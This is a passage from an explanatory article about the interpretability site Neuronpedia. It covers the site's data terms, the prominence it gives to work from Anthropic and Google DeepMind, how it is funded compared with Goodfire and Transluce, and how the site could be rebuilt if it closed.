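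Neuronpedia saves the searches and steering runs of people who use its live tools. According to its terms, the site has no advertisements or third-party trackers. Users can have their data deleted by emailing from their registered address. The team may export users' contributions, such as labels, for other researchers to analyse, but leaves out email and IP addresses.

The terms don't set a time limit for keeping saved prompts or make clear whether a prompt counts as a contribution that the team may export. They date from January 2025, before the site had attribution graphs or NLAs, so they don't mention text entered into those tools. Visitors should avoid entering anything confidential, especially names or private details, since removing an email address would leave those in the prompt.

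### How much influence do AI companies have?

Anthropic supports Neuronpedia and supplies many of the tools the site promotes most. In late November 2026, the home page listed 35 releases (collections of features or tools) and marked nine of them "Featured".

| Source | Featured | Other releases |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic or its Fellows programme | 5 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 0 |
| Other AI companies | 0 | 4 |
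| Chanin and Bloom | 0 | 7 |
| Everyone else, mostly academics, nonprofits and individuals | 2 | 14 |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind account for seven of the nine featured releases but only one of the other 26. Outsiders can get their work hosted, but visitors are more likely to notice work from these two companies. That could lead newcomers to treat the companies' methods as standard and overlook their weaknesses.

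A more innocent explanation is that companies can afford to build large, polished tools, which a host would want to feature regardless of who funds it. Neuronpedia began working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic when it needed useful things to host, and anyone can use the results for free. Visitors can also test the tools for faults.

Neuronpedia also hosts work that reflects badly on its main product, such as AxBench, which is critical of SAE steering even in its full title. A host trying to protect the reputation of SAEs could have left it out.

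The Gemma Scope request is the clearest sign of a company's influence, though a minor one. Nanda suggested that Decode apply for money to make dashboards for his own team's SAEs. Lin gave few details at first. When Chen asked for more openness, Lin replied that he had been "semi-concerned" that Google DeepMind might not want some specifics made public, then added the details because the project was already public. Nothing suggests that Google DeepMind had asked him to keep quiet, but he had withheld information from donors in case a partner objected. Decode expected to spend the whole grant on computing, so it didn't stand to profit.

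There is no public evidence that Anthropic has influenced a decision about what Neuronpedia hosts, but outsiders can't easily test for such influence. Neuronpedia doesn't publish a list of the submissions it has turned down, so outsiders can't tell whether critical work is less likely to be accepted. They also can't tell whether losing Anthropic's support would close the site or only be an inconvenience.

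Bias aside, visitors can run Anthropic's tools only on other developers' models, so they can scrutinise the company's methods but learn little about the models it sells.

### Investors instead of donors

Goodfire has far more money than Neuronpedia. In 2025, less than a year after its founding, it announced a $50 million Series A led by Menlo Ventures, with Anthropic taking part (*Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*). In early 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. The two rounds total about 1,200 times Neuronpedia's known grants, though the ratio would be lower if it included grants whose amounts aren't public.

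Goodfire's funding has paid for work that Neuronpedia could not afford. The company reports that it halved how often one language model made things up, and that it found a new class of possible markers for Alzheimer's disease by studying an AI model trained on biological data. Its partners include Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research centre.

Goodfire closed its free browser despite having money from investors. It now uses its platform for its own research and with selected customers. The company has never said why it closed the browser, but free users bring in no revenue, and investors expect a return.

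According to its terms, Neuronpedia has no plans to make money, which frees it from commercial pressure but leaves it dependent on grants. Lin considered seeking investors in 2023, though he doubted that an AI safety game would return more than the stock market. He now tells donors that raising the chance of a good outcome from AI by even 0.01% would be worth many lives. Nobody can measure an effect that small, so donors have to judge the site by whether researchers find it useful.

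Transluce, the nonprofit behind Monitor, also relies on donations. In March 2026, four Manifund regrantors, including Nanda, gave it $10,000 each.

### If Neuronpedia closed

Other people could legally rebuild most of Neuronpedia, because its code and data carry the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change or sell them if they keep the copyright notice. The licence can't cover things that belong to someone else, such as the parameters of Google's models.

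The stored pages would be the easiest part to save. The public exports contained all of the site's public data in March 2025, and the five terabytes the site holds now would fit on one large hard drive. But the exports are in Neuronpedia's storage, so someone would need to copy them while that storage was still being paid for. Some of the models the tools rely on are also on Hugging Face, a separate company's site for sharing AI models. These include compressed versions of the networks that write NLA descriptions for Gemma and Llama.

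Anyone can set up a copy of the website in a few clicks through a commercial hosting service, then load the saved data. A research group that needs one model could also restore live tests and steering on its own GPU. According to the setup guide, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, a local copy can run only one model server at a time because the models need so much memory and computing power. Restoring all of Neuronpedia's live models would take far more hardware. When the site had one tiny model, Lin estimated that servers would cost $36,000–60,000 a year.

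Links would be harder to preserve. Papers and blog posts link to pages on neuronpedia.org, and some websites embed its dashboards. Even if someone hosted a copy elsewhere, these links and embeds would break unless the owner of neuronpedia.org redirected them. Saved steering runs and searches would probably be lost too, since they are private until someone shares the link and are unlikely to be in the public exports. A reader could still look up a feature by its model, SAE and number, but might not be able to see the steered text a paper linked to.

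The work of keeping the site current would be the hardest thing to replace. New models need new SAEs, dashboards and labels, and the software changes along with the research. When Lin released the code, he said the biggest risk was that other people would find it too poorly documented or organised to use. He also expected his team to keep doing most of the work on new collaborations for a while. A successor would need someone who could learn the system and maintain it full time. In Lin's 2024 budget, his living costs and taxes came to at least $150,000 a year, more than twice the cost of the servers.
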